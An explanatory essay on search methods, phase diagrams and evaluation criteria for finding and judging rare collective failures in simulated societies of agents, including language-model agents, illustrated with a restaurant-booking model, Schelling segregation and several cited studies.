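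The score is high where repeated runs at one setting fall into two groups. The results are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and sorted, and the score is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring results divided by the mean gap. Results of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 have equal gaps and score 0. Results of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 score 1.5.

A small population of programs, called searchers, then explores the parameter space, each occupying one setting at a time. If a setting has had fewer than a minimum number of runs, the searcher runs the simulation there. If it has had the maximum, the searcher moves on. Between those limits, the searcher chooses at random whether to run the simulation again or move on, and a higher score makes another run more likely. Searchers can move only to neighbouring settings, and they favour neighbours with high scores and directions that lead towards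 searchers at better-scoring settings. In a test on two parameters, the searchers located the change to thrashing after 20,046 runs, about a sixth of the 121,810 that a full sweep would have taken. Smaller sweeps afterwards confirmed the result.

That is a useful saving, but Brueckner and Parunak already knew of this kind of boundary from another version of their model and designed the score with it in mind. A setting that fails in every run can score as low as one that never fails, since in both cases the results form a single group. The searchers are therefore drawn only to settings at the boundary of a failure where chance decides the outcome.

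### Searching for outcomes that differ

*Novelty search* needs no definition of failure. It rewards a setting if its outcome is unlike earlier outcomes. In the version that Woolley and Stanley describe, the novelty of an outcome x is its average distance to its m nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m)/m.

The neighbours come from the current generation of settings and from an archive of unusual past outcomes. The algorithm then varies the most novel settings, just as a genetic algorithm varies the highest-scoring ones.

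Suppose a researcher describes each evening in the restaurant model by the share of diners who eat and the share of tables that are empty. Every setting without a shortage gives the same result, 100% and 20%, so once the archive holds enough of these settings, another one scores 0. The first setting with a shortage might give 72% and 43%. Its distance from the others is √(0.28² + 0.23²), or 0.36, and the search now concentrates on variations of it. Until the search finds that first shortage, though, all settings score the same and it is no better than a random search.

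Goal exploration picks a random outcome as its target, finds the past run that came closest to it, changes that run's parameters slightly and runs the simulation again. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, applied this method to a simulation in which patches of matter move, merge and mutate on a grid. They measured seven properties of each run and divided each property into five ranges. Goal exploration reached 576 combinations of ranges, compared with 205 for random search. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) also found, in a related system, that goal exploration produced the greatest variety of behaviour, although random search produced the greatest variety of parameters.

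*Pattern Space Exploration*, which Chérel and colleagues designed for agent-based models, replaces distances with counts.

1. Choose a few outputs, preferably two or three, and divide the space of possible outputs into cells.
2. Run some random settings and count how many outcomes land in each cell.
3. Draw two settings at random and keep the one whose cell has the lower count. Do this twice to get two parents.
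4. Combine the parents' parameter values, alter the result slightly, and run it.
5. Add one to the count of the cell where the new outcome lands. If several settings now share a cell, keep one of them at random. Then return to step 3.

Chérel and colleagues tested the method on simulated flocking birds, with five parameters (such as how far a bird can see) and three outputs. They tried 100,000 settings with 100 seeds each, for a total of 10 million runs. The method found all five kinds of flocking that physicists had already described. It also found more distinct outcomes than a full grid, a Latin hypercube or a Sobol sequence, and missed few of the outcomes that those designs found.

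Their second case, a model of 1,145 cities in the former Soviet Union, had no known answer. The model had eight parameters and took about 40 seconds to run. The search made 36 million runs, which took 400,000 hours of computing, and found 4,555 distinct outcomes. In some, the urban population fell by half within 30 years. New outcomes stopped appearing after about 13.5 million runs. Chérel and colleagues point out that this could mean that none remained, or that the search could hardly reach the rest.

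In the flocking test, Chérel and colleagues summarised the 100 runs at each setting by their median. This would be dangerous in a safety study, because a setting where 40 runs ended in disaster could look much like one where none did. Recording the share of runs that fail, or the result of the worst tenth, would avoid this.

*Surprise search* favors settings whose outcomes differ from a prediction. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) predict the outcomes of the current generation of settings from at least two previous ones, and score each setting by how far its outcome is from the prediction. If 100% of diners ate two generations ago and 90% in the last one, a straight-line prediction is 80%. A setting where everyone eats would then count as surprising, although it is not novel. The algorithm can therefore return to regions that novelty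 search would avoid. In 60 randomly generated robot mazes, surprise search solved the maze faster and more often, on average, than novelty search. But the prediction only extrapolates from the search's own recent results, so an outcome can differ from it without surprising any researcher.

### Finding the extent of a failure

Once a search has produced some failures, researchers can use *scenario discovery* to find the conditions those failures have in common. It describes these conditions as a box, meaning a range for each of a few parameters. A common algorithm starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of failures among the remaining runs.

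Widening a box to capture more failures can also bring in harmless settings. In the restaurant grid, the box "at least 5% of diners with assistants and at least seven bookings each" holds 30 settings, all of which fail, but this is only 64% of the 47 failures. Lowering the thresholds to 4% of diners and five bookings captures 43 failures, or 91%, along with six harmless settings. Neither box fits exactly because the boundary is a curve, but restaurants could turn either into a rule about when to act. Scenario discovery cannot describe a failure that is absent from the runs it starts with.

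A surrogate can then locate the boundary with few extra runs. Here the surrogate is a quick-to-compute formula that researchers fit to the results of whole runs, unlike the surrogates in the previous section, which replace a language-model agent. The formula estimates the outcome for each untried setting and how uncertain that estimate is. Researchers then run the setting for which the formula's prediction of whether the system will fail is least certain.

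With one parameter, searching for the boundary between safe and failing settings amounts to repeated halving. Suppose each assistant books five tables, and runs have shown no shortage when 1% of diners have an assistant and a shortage when 10% do. The next four runs show no shortage at 5.5%, a shortage at 7.75%, a shortage at 6.63% and no shortage at 6.06%. They place the boundary, which is actually at 6.25%, within an interval of about half a percentage point. Evenly spaced runs would need fifteen to do the same. This reduction in runs depends on there being only one boundary. If a second region of failure lies where the surrogate confidently predicts safety, the search is unlikely to test it.

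### Which method finds a small, unforeseen failure?

| Method | Where the next run goes | Small failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time | Along a line from the starting point | Any that need two changes together |
| Full grid | The next grid point | Any that fit between grid lines |
| Random or Latin hypercube | Anywhere | Any that occupy much less than 1/n of the space, for n settings |
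| Genetic algorithm with a damage score | Near the most damaging settings | Any whose damage is not in the score, or that lie beyond harmless settings |
| Searchers for split results | Near settings whose runs fall into two groups | Any with a boundary where chance plays no part |
| Novelty search and Pattern Space Exploration | Near settings with rare outcomes | Any that look ordinary on the chosen outputs, or have no unusual outcomes nearby |
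| Surprise search | Near settings that defy the recent trend | Any that continue the trend |
| Surrogate | Where its estimate is uncertain | Pockets inside a region it rates as safe |

The table omits scenario discovery because it doesn't choose which runs to do. Of the methods in the table, novelty search and Pattern Space Exploration seem most suitable, since they don't need a description of the failure and they keep searching after finding one. The flocking test is the most relevant evidence because it compared Pattern Space Exploration with three standard designs on an agent-based model. But flocks, mazes and patterns on a grid are very different from a society of language models, and 10 million runs is a large number.

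The advantage may also not always carry over. A search for rare outcomes works by small steps, so it does best when the settings around a failure already look slightly unusual. If the system behaves normally right up to a sudden boundary, as the restaurants do, the search has nothing to follow and can find the first failing setting only by luck. The Flow-Lenia search may have been lucky in this way. At around its 6,000th trial, it found a set of parameters that sharply increased the variety of outcomes. A researcher who had stopped at 5,000 trials would have seen a much narrower range.

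It seems wise to use some of the runs for random settings throughout the search. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* supports mixing random and targeted settings. Sampling only a region of interest gave variety inside that region but little elsewhere, and sampling the whole space had the opposite effect. Balancing the two kept the overall variety.

Researchers can also search a small version of the system first. Michel and colleagues picked 40 very different settings from their archive and reran them at six grid sizes and seven durations, for 1,680 runs in all. At the largest size, some runs formed structures too big to fit in the original grid. For AI societies, this suggests searching widely with a few agents that need little compute, then running large populations at a varied selection of settings. Rerunning only the settings that failed with few agents would miss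 failures that need a large population.

### Every search depends on what it measures

On the worst evenings in the restaurant model, every table is booked but most stay empty. If the only output is the number of bookings, these evenings look like the best ones, and no search method can correct that. A novelty search would not distinguish them from evenings when diners fill the restaurants.

The choice of measures strongly influences which patterns a search finds in Lenia-like systems. In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, hand-designed measures led to a wide variety of spreading patterns but few "animals", the compact patterns that interested the researchers most. Measures that a neural network learned during the search led to more animals. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020) found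 that one measure best captured variety among compact patterns and a different one best captured it among spreading patterns.

Adding outputs helps only up to a point. The Flow-Lenia experiment divided each of seven properties into five ranges, which gives 78,125 combinations, and the search reached 576 of them. Many of the rest may be impossible, but nobody can tell which without trying. Outputs can also stop distinguishing one run from another when the system grows. On the larger grids, some of the coarser measures of how matter was spread out gave nearly the same value for every run.

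A search can also go wrong when a project defines the same output in more than one way. Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2025), in *HEAS*, give the example of an ecological simulation where the search program uses the amount of living matter at the last step, while the program that compares the finalists uses the average over the whole run. The search may then favour policies with high peaks over ones that do steadily well. In their main experiment, using one definition at every stage halved the rate at which the rankings disagreed, from 12.2% to 6.1%. A shared definition does not help if it is a bad one. Zhang and colleagues also report that random search beat their genetic algorithm on a simple model of wolves and sheep, so the genetic algorithm's added complexity is not always worthwhile.

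### AI systems that direct the search

People can notice things that aren't recorded in any output. Woolley and Stanley let a person look at the candidates, pick the promising ones, and then use novelty search to produce variations. In the robot mazes, this was three to four times as efficient as novelty search alone. But people typically tire after 10 to 20 generations. Since 2024, several groups have tried giving this role to AI models.

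*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model trained on pictures and captions to turn an image of each simulation into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. The search then looks for a set of simulations in which even the most similar pairs have very different numbers. This produced flocking patterns that Kumar and colleagues had not seen before, with no hand-picked outputs. The choice of vision model still affects the results, because it determines which simulations the search treats as similar. A text model could compare transcripts from a society of language models in the same way, but two transcripts can read alike even when their simulations end with very different distributions of money.

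Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model that uses what the simulation has produced so far to generate a written description of what to aim for next, so the goal can change during the search. But the search then aims at things a model can come up with and describe, so it may be a poor way to find failures that nobody has thought of.

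Language models have also begun to design social experiments. The system in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) proposes mechanisms behind a result and runs experiments to tell them apart, for instance by changing the profiles of a chosen percentage of the simulated people. A separate agent handles the statistical design. *From Script to Stage* (2025), which also uses language models to draft experiments, warns that the models are unreliable at rigorous design because they invent things and their output is hard to verify.

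In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) connected agents running GPT-4o to a simulation of how drug crystals form. One agent plans the experiment, another writes the code for each run, and an ordinary program executes it and returns any error messages. When a user asked how to grow larger crystals, GPT-4o on its own suggested slowing the cooling from 5.25 °C an hour to about 3 °C an hour. The agents simulated both rates and found that, contrary to this suggestion, the faster cooling gave larger crystals.

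The agents then recommended cooling faster than either of the two rates they had compared. The procedure that Xia and colleagues gave them also changes only one parameter at a time. In the restaurant model, agents following this procedure from the starting point would have raised the number of assistants and the number of bookings separately, and reported that neither causes a shortage. Testing every pair of changes as well would add only ten experiments for five parameters, and would have revealed the shortage.

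## How do you recognise a phase and find where it ends?

A sweep produces thousands of runs. To turn them into a map that labels each setting with its phase, researchers choose an *order parameter*, a measured quantity whose value differs between phases. For a group that votes yes or no, it could be the balance of opinion, which is near zero when the group is divided and near +1 or −1 when almost everyone agrees. A *phase boundary* is the set of parameter values at which one kind of collective behaviour changes to another.

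The best-mapped example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling worked out in the early 1970s by moving pawns on a chessboard. Two groups share the board, and some squares stay empty. If fewer than a third of an agent's neighbours belong to its own group, it moves to the nearest empty square where at least a third do. The board always ended up divided into large blocks, each occupied by one group, although every agent would have stayed in a mixed neighbourhood.

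Gauvin, Vannimenus and Nadal (2009), in *Phase diagram of a Schelling segregation model*, turned a variant of this into a map with two axes. One is the tolerance T, the largest share of unlike neighbours that an agent accepts among the eight squares around it. The other is the share of squares that are empty. Agents on a 50 × 50 board take turns in random order and may move to any empty square that satisfies them, even if they are already content. The order parameter is based on clusters, meaning groups of same-coloured agents joined side by side. If cluster c contains n_c of the N agents, then

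s = 2 Σ n_c² / N².

With 100 agents, two clusters of 50 give s = 1, and twenty clusters of five give 0.1.

The early part of a run mostly reflects how the researcher set up the board, so it must be discarded, but it can be hard to tell when that part is over. At a tolerance of one half with 5% of squares empty, the share of contented agents rose from about 60% to nearly 100% within ten steps, while the clusters kept merging long afterwards. A researcher who watched only contentment would have started measuring too soon. Gauvin and colleagues averaged over 30,000 steps after the board had settled. Larger populations usually take longer to settle. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, lengthened the runs in proportion to the number of agents and discarded the first 70% of each.

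### The phases of a segregated city

With few empty squares, raising the tolerance takes the board through three phases.

| Phase | Tolerance | Segregation s | Empty squares that a red agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | low | near 0 | all |
| Segregated | intermediate, up to about 3/4 | near 1 | about half |
| Mixed | high | near 0 | almost none |

The last column is a second order parameter. The map needs it because segregation alone does not distinguish a city where nobody minds the neighbours from one where people would like to move but no available home suits them. A safety researcher would want to tell the two apart.

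The order parameter s can also miss a phase. When half the squares are empty and tolerance is low, the board looks segregated, but s is very small because the gaps break each colour's territory into separate clusters. Gauvin and colleagues corrected this by replacing each 2 × 2 block with a single square of the local majority, which raised s to nearly 1. With still more empty squares, they found a fourth phase of small one-colour clusters scattered across a mostly vacant board.

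Hazan and Randon-Furling (2012), in *A Schelling model with switching agents*, added a third axis, the fraction f of agents that never move but switch colour at random. These could represent flats that a housing association allocates without regard to group. In averages over 50 runs per setting, increasing f turned a segregated city into a mixed one. With 95% of squares occupied and a tolerance of 0.3, fluctuations peaked at the change, near f = 0.25, and the peak was more marked on larger boards. At other tolerances, the change happened gradually near f = 0.5, with no peak. So the boundary between the same two phases can be sharp in only part of the map.

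Their low-tolerance phase also differs from the frozen one. Agents move to a random empty square without checking it, so at low tolerance they keep moving and the city stays mixed. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 versions of the rules and found only three kinds of map, with zero, one or two transitions in segregation. Several other measures of segregation gave the same three kinds. In the versions with no visible transition, the amount of movement still changed at a particular threshold, so it helps to record at least one measure of activity alongside any measure of the final pattern.

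### How does each setting get its label?

The simplest way to label runs is by a written rule. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that sometimes form a rotating circle, a behaviour the researchers call milling. A run counts as milling if the robots move at their set speed and the distances of the nearest and farthest robots from the centre differ by less than 1%. The rule is clear and anyone can apply it, but it doesn't distinguish between the robots' five other kinds of behaviour, which include forming clumps and breaking apart.

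A clustering algorithm needs no such definitions. It groups runs whose measurements are similar, so it can separate out a kind of behaviour that nobody had thought to define. Somebody still has to work out what the runs in each group have in common, and the number of groups depends on the algorithm's settings.

With either method, researchers should label the runs before summarising them, because an average can hide a split between two outcomes. Near the edge of their frozen phase, Gauvin and colleagues found that runs at the same setting could end frozen or segregated, depending on the order in which agents moved. They did 100 runs at each setting there, and gave a setting a single label only if more than 95% of its runs ended the same way.

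*Fine structure of phase diagram for social impact theory* (Malarz and Wołoszyn, 2025) labels each parameter setting with all the outcomes seen in 1,000 runs. Each of the model's 441 agents starts with a different opinion and tends to adopt whichever opinion has the most influence on it. Once nobody holds an opinion, it never comes back. One parameter sets how quickly influence fades with distance, and the other sets how random the choices are. The label "1" means that every run reached consensus, "12" means that some runs kept two opinions, and "123456" means that the runs ended with anything from one opinion to more than five.

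Such a label does not show how common each outcome is, so Malarz and Wołoszyn also mapped the frequencies. The label also depends on the number of runs, because a rare outcome can be missed when there are few.

The map also depends on how long the runs last. When Malarz and Wołoszyn lengthened their runs from a thousand steps to a million, the region of consensus grew and the region with many opinions shrank. They think that any population with some randomness in its choices would eventually reach consensus, and they admit that "phase diagram" is partly a marketing term for what they drew. A state is *metastable* if it lasts a long time even though another state is more stable. Metastable states matter for safety if they outlast the system's period of use. For example, a market that will run for a month can do damage the whole time in such a state. Runs should therefore be as long as the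 period the researcher cares about.

### Is the change sharp or gradual?

Near a sharp boundary, a small change in conditions can transform a society, perhaps with little warning, whereas a gradual change leaves more time to react. A steep curve is weak evidence of a sharp boundary, because any curve looks steep if the axis covers a wide enough range. Researchers have four better tests, but each can mislead.

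One way to tell a sudden jump from a gradual change is to plot a histogram of the results of individual runs near the boundary. If the outcome jumps, some runs end on one side and some on the other, so the histogram has two peaks. *Discontinuous phase transition in an open-ended Naming Game* (2014), which simulates agents negotiating a shared vocabulary, found two such peaks. If the outcome changes gradually, the histogram usually has one peak, which moves as the parameter changes. On Gauvin and colleagues' board, the results for neighbouring tolerances are clearly separate when 24% of squares are empty and merge when more than half are empty.

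Another test measures fluctuations by multiplying the variance of the order parameter by the number of agents, N. If the agents decide independently, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the product stays the same in a larger population. If the whole population is instead equally likely to be in either of two states, with order parameters m₁ and m₂, the variance is (m₁ − m₂)²/4 at any size, and the product grows in proportion to N. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) found approximately this growth in a model of spreading behaviour. But the test can miss a sharp boundary. Gauvin and colleagues found no clear peak in fluctuations between the frozen and segregated phases, although s jumps from about 0 to about 1. They measured fluctuations within runs, and a frozen board changes very little during a run.

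De Nobili's experiment shows how the test can go wrong in the other direction. Copies of a small language model sat on a grid, and each was told the states of its four neighbours and asked to choose yes or no. The parameter was the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. With all three models tested, fluctuations peaked at some temperature and the peak grew with the size of the grid. De Nobili then fitted a formula to the individual choices:

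log-odds of yes = 2(h + Jk).

Here k is the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no, J is how strongly an agent follows its neighbours, and h is its own preference for one of the words. In all three models h was much larger than J, so the agents agreed mainly because they shared a preference. Raising the temperature gradually weakened this preference, so the change was smooth and there was no true phase transition.

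For Mistral, one of the models, the growing peak may have come from the experiment's design. De Nobili swapped yes and no in half the simulations, then pooled all the results. On a 20 × 20 grid, the average opinion was close to 1 in one half of the simulations and −0.5 in the other. De Nobili's measure ignores the sign, so this difference contributes a variance of 0.0625 regardless of the number of agents. On a 35 × 35 grid, the difference alone would produce a peak of about 64 to 77, and the measured peak was about 80. De Nobili attributes the growth to ordinary random variation, but variation between independent agents would not make this measure grow.

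A test for *hysteresis* checks whether the present state depends on past conditions. Researchers raise a parameter in small steps, starting each run from the previous run's final state, and then lower it in the same way. If the results differ on the way down, reversing a change in the parameter does not reverse its effect. In the restaurant model, which is an extreme case, assistants driven out by a high enough cancellation fee don't return when the fee is lowered, because an assistant is useless while few other people have one. Groups of language models can also show hysteresis.

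Researchers can also start runs at the same setting from very different states, as *Hysteresis and disorder-induced order in continuous kinetic-like opinion dynamics in complex networks* (2020) did. Speed matters in both versions. A sweep that moves too fast produces a difference only because the population has not had time to adjust, so researchers should repeat it more slowly and see whether the difference shrinks. In a small population, chance may push runs back and forth between two states so often that no hysteresis appears.

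*Finite-size scaling* means studying how a transition shifts and sharpens as the population grows. In *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion*, the boundary shifted in proportion to 1/N, where N is the population size. In an invented example, a boundary that follows this rule and is at 10% with 100 agents and 9% with 200 would be at 8% in a very large population. Other systems follow other rules. In one simulated market, the share of harmful agents needed for a collapse kept falling as the market grew. Researchers therefore need to test several population sizes to find out which rule applies.

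Physicists often describe a peak's growth as a power of the system's size and compare the exponent with those of known transitions. This is risky with small populations. For Phi-4-mini, another model De Nobili tested, the peak grew as the width of the grid to the power 1.75, exactly as in the Ising model, the standard theoretical model of a magnet. But neighbours had almost no influence on the Phi-4-mini agents, so De Nobili treats the match as a coincidence. Itkin warns of the same danger and adds that a shared influence on all the agents can produce a power law without a phase transition. Testing more sizes would help, but De Nobili's study already took about a billion model calls to cover grids from 10 to 35 agents wide.

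Each test can fail, so it is best to use more than one. *Fundamental ingredients for the emergence of discontinuous phase transitions* (2018) studies agents that tend to follow the majority around them. One version on a regular grid had two peaks and fluctuations that grew with system size, but no hysteresis. With language models, it also makes sense to check whether the agents respond to each other at all, as De Nobili did.

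### How a failure threshold can create a jump

Safety tests often record only whether a run failed, which can make a smooth change look abrupt. Suppose each run gets a severity score and counts as a failure at 1 or above. As a parameter rises, the average score climbs steadily from 0.5 to 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. The failure rate then goes from 16% to 84% while the average moves from 0.9 to 1.1, which is a fifth of the sweep. In a population a hundred times as large, where more individual differences cancel out, the standard deviation might be 0.01, and the same rise in failures would take a fiftieth of the sweep. The failure curve gets steeper as the population grows, as it would at a phase boundary, even though the average score still rises steadily.

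*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect in tests of single AI models, where smooth improvement can look like a sudden new ability if a benchmark only marks answers right or wrong. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection to many reported jumps in ability. They replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement.

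*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of measure in a simulated financial market. A run counts as a collapse if its severity score reaches 1 on any of 30 days. The probability of collapse rises steeply over a narrow range of harmful agents, but the severity score changes smoothly through the same range. The steep rise alone is therefore poor evidence of a phase transition. The location of the boundary also depends on how collapse is defined. With stricter cut-offs, the boundary for the largest populations moved beyond the tested range.

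Some jumps do survive the check. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models with different seeds and found that their exact-match scores fell into two groups. The results still clustered when it replaced those scores with a continuous measure of error. Researchers who sweep a simulated society can run the same check if they save the underlying scores as well as the verdicts.

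A threshold can still be useful when it corresponds to something real, such as a bank running out of cash. The failure boundary then matters to the people who run the system, even if it is not a phase boundary.

### How precisely do the runs locate the boundary?

Researchers often put the boundary where half the runs fail. That point usually lies between two tested settings, so they estimate it by drawing a straight line between the failure rates at those settings. Suppose 3 of 12 runs fail when 2% of agents are harmful, and 8 of 12 fail at 3%. The failure rate rises from 25% to 66.7%, and the line crosses 50% at 2.6%. In a population of 100, no run can have 2.6 harmful agents, so the estimate only places the boundary between two and three agents.

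Twelve other seeds would have given a different boundary. To estimate how different, researchers use the *bootstrap*. They draw twelve seeds at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats, and recalculate the boundary from the runs with those seeds. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the boundaries. If every setting used the same twelve seeds, each redrawn set should be used at every setting, because a seed that produces unusual results at one setting may do so at the next.

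Some draws contain no boundary. In the example, about 7% of draws have fewer than six failures at 3%, so if 3% was the highest setting tested, the failure rate in those draws never reaches half. Zhang and colleagues had this problem more often when they estimated an exponent for how the boundary changes with population size. Their estimate from six sizes was 0.222, but only 3,726 of their 10,000 bootstrap draws had a boundary at all six. Those draws gave a 95% interval of 0.206 to 0.277. Using every draw, with whichever sizes had a boundary, gave a wider interval of 0.152 to 0.283.

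The wider interval is safer to quote, because keeping only the complete draws makes the result look more certain than it is. A draw is incomplete when the boundary for at least one size falls outside the tested range. Running a few more settings beyond the boundary would largely avoid this problem.

The safe side of the boundary is uncertain too. If a setting's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in twelve runs is (1 − p)^12, which falls to 5% when p is about 22%. So after twelve runs without a failure, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22%.

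| Runs, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Vega and colleagues ran each setting ten times and used the deepest colour on their maps for settings where the behaviour appeared every time. The first row of the table shows that the behaviour could still be absent in a quarter of runs at such a setting. That may be acceptable when the aim is to make robots circle, but it is a weak guarantee if the runs without the behaviour are disasters.

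Runs at neighbouring settings can add some confidence. If 25 settings in one region had twelve runs each and none of the 300 runs failed, the average failure rate across the region is probably below 1%. But one of the 25 settings could still fail in a fifth of its runs. Treating them all as equally safe assumes that the region is a single phase, which the runs were supposed to establish.

### What a two-dimensional map hides

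A printed map has two axes, but most simulations have more than two parameters. Vega and colleagues' simulation has five: the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the distance and angle of their vision. Each map varies two of these and fixes the other three, so it shows one slice of a larger space. In the slice that varies the number of robots and the angle of vision, milling appears only in a narrow band. Vega and colleagues chose their slices based on early runs and their knowledge of the system, and say they cannot guarantee that these were the most informative.

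With ten values for each of five parameters, a two-parameter slice shows 100 of the 100,000 settings. There are ten such slices through any central setting, one for each pair of parameters, and together they cover 856 settings, less than 1% of the total. A failure that occurs only when at least three parameters differ from their central values will not appear on any of these slices.

A single slice of the restaurant model can be misleading. In the earlier sweep of a square with 1,000 tables and 800 diners, 47 of the 100 combinations of assistants and bookings caused a shortage. With 400 diners, none of the same 100 combinations does, so a researcher who happened to fix the number of diners at 400 would have found no failures. A slice can also distort the shape of a region, because two patches of failure that look separate on a map may join up at another value of a hidden parameter.

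Drawing the same slice at several values of a hidden parameter helps, as does colouring each point by the worst result found at any of those values. This takes more runs than using one fixed value, but a safe colour then means that no tested value of the hidden parameter produced a failure at that point.

Sometimes parameters combine, so a map needs fewer axes. In the restaurant model, the four parameters behind a shortage reduce to two: the extra bookings per diner, a(k − 1), and the tables per diner, T/D. A map with those two axes shows the whole boundary. For a model too complicated to solve by hand, researchers can guess such a combination and test it by running very different settings that share the same values on both axes. If the outcomes differ, the axes leave out something that affects them.

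## How is a phase judged good or bad, expected or surprising?

Once a sweep has mapped the phases, an evaluator has to judge whether each one is bad and whether anyone expected it. These two judgements sort the phases into four classes, each of which calls for different work.

| | Expected | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Use it as the baseline, and measure how far it lies from the nearest boundary | Find out what causes it, and whether a real system could copy it |
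| **Bad** | Check that existing safeguards work at those settings | Rule out a fault in the simulation, find the mechanism and design a safeguard |

In the restaurant model, the settings with no shortage are good and expected. In the phase where everyone has an assistant, about 19 of the 80 diners go without a table. This is bad but hardly surprising, since Leibo described this kind of failure before anyone quantified it. Even fewer people eat when only half of them have assistants, which is bad and slightly surprising. Combining both judgements into a single score would be a mistake, because an expected disaster could get the same score as a harmless oddity.

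### What makes a phase bad?

The simplest measure is total welfare, the sum of how well everyone does, but it can hide poor outcomes for a large group. *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (2019) simulated a population whose members could adopt several kinds of AI system. In the end, 54% used selfish systems and the rest used none. The adopters scored 370 on average and the others −104. The average over the whole population is about 152, which looks healthy even though nearly half the population averaged below zero.

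Revenue can be misleading in a similar way. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), 100 language-model agents earned wages and ran businesses in a simulated town. A twelvefold rise in tourist demand increased business revenue 4.62-fold, but the distribution of wealth barely changed over two simulated weeks.

An evaluator can look at the worst-off group instead. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that existing inequalities may grow if AI agents are better at getting things like concert tickets and mortgages, and richer people have more of these agents. It quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only within a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Diners without an assistant could object on this ground, regardless of the total.

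People who use AI can end up worse off than people who don't. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put GPT agents and human participants in the same traffic game. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The overall average of 71 minutes describes neither group. If each agent had been travelling on behalf of a user, the AI users would have had the longer journeys.

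One setting can also have higher total welfare than another but leave its worst-off members worse off. In the square with 100 tables and 80 diners, where requests arrive in random order, about 63 people eat if half the diners have assistants that each try to book three tables, but a diner without an assistant has a 62.5% chance of eating. If everyone has an assistant that tries to book five, about 61 people eat and everyone has a 76% chance.

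Another criterion is whether the society keeps performing its basic functions. DigiconAsia reports that in the Emergence World experiment, the town run by GPT-5 Mini recorded only two crimes, but all its agents died within a week because they neglected their essential needs. The town would have scored very well on a test that counted only broken rules.

Reversibility matters because a phase is less bad if the society can recover from it. The MIT Media Lab describes two simulated fisheries that crashed equally hard. In one, the agents cut back at different times, and one agent fishing heavily during a fragile recovery was enough to cause another collapse. In the other, the agents used a shared protocol to exchange signals about how they were adapting, so they cut back at about the same time and the fish returned. An evaluator who compared only the depth of the crashes would have put both fisheries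 in the same class.

The last criterion is human influence over outcomes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses an economy in which all activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. Total output in such an economy could still be very high. To measure influence in a simulation, researchers can change what the simulated people want, rerun the same setting, and see how far the outcome shifts toward the new preferences. They can also measure how much a person loses by opting out.

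A single phase of the restaurant model can meet some of these criteria and fail others. In this example, every diner has an assistant that tries to book five tables, and the cut-offs are invented.

| Criterion | Cut-off | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | At least 72 of 80 diners eat | 61 eat | Fails |
| Worst-off | Nobody's chance of a table is below 75% | 76% for everyone | Passes |
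| Function | Diners use at least half the tables | 61 of 100 | Passes |
| Reversibility | A cancellation fee of half a meal's value ends the phase | It takes about 105% | Fails |
| Human influence | Giving up the assistant costs at most 10 points of chance | The chance drops from 76% to 25% | Fails |

The restaurants might be happy with this phase. If a meal is worth as much to the restaurant as to the diner, a fee of half a meal's value on each of the 39 cancelled tables brings in about as much as the 19 missing diners would have. The phase would therefore not be judged bad by a criterion based on restaurant income.

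### Who sets the cut-offs, and when?

Researchers tend to set the cut-offs by default, because they write the program. That is fine for technical cut-offs, such as how long a shortage must last before it counts. But knowing how to program a simulation doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many people may go without dinner. The people who would live with the outcome, or a regulator acting for them, have a better claim to make that decision. The system's operator usually has a reason to prefer a lenient cut-off, as the restaurants do. If these groups disagree, researchers can report the verdict under each group's cut-off.

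Whoever chooses the criterion and its threshold should do so before the runs. The phase in the table passes the worst-off criterion at 75% and would fail it at 80%, and either threshold would have seemed reasonable in advance. Someone who already knows the result can choose the threshold that gives the verdict they want.

A cut-off fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, used measurements of single agents to predict how groups of 32 would behave when they discussed a factual claim. The theory implied that a group could no longer settle on the wrong answer once each agent read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. Fukushima decided beforehand that this boundary would count as found if, among groups that started with at most a quarter of their members correct,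 fewer than 20% reached a wrong consensus within eight rounds. Across 1,414 runs, the share never fell below 20%, and it was 75% even at the setting where agents read the fewest messages.

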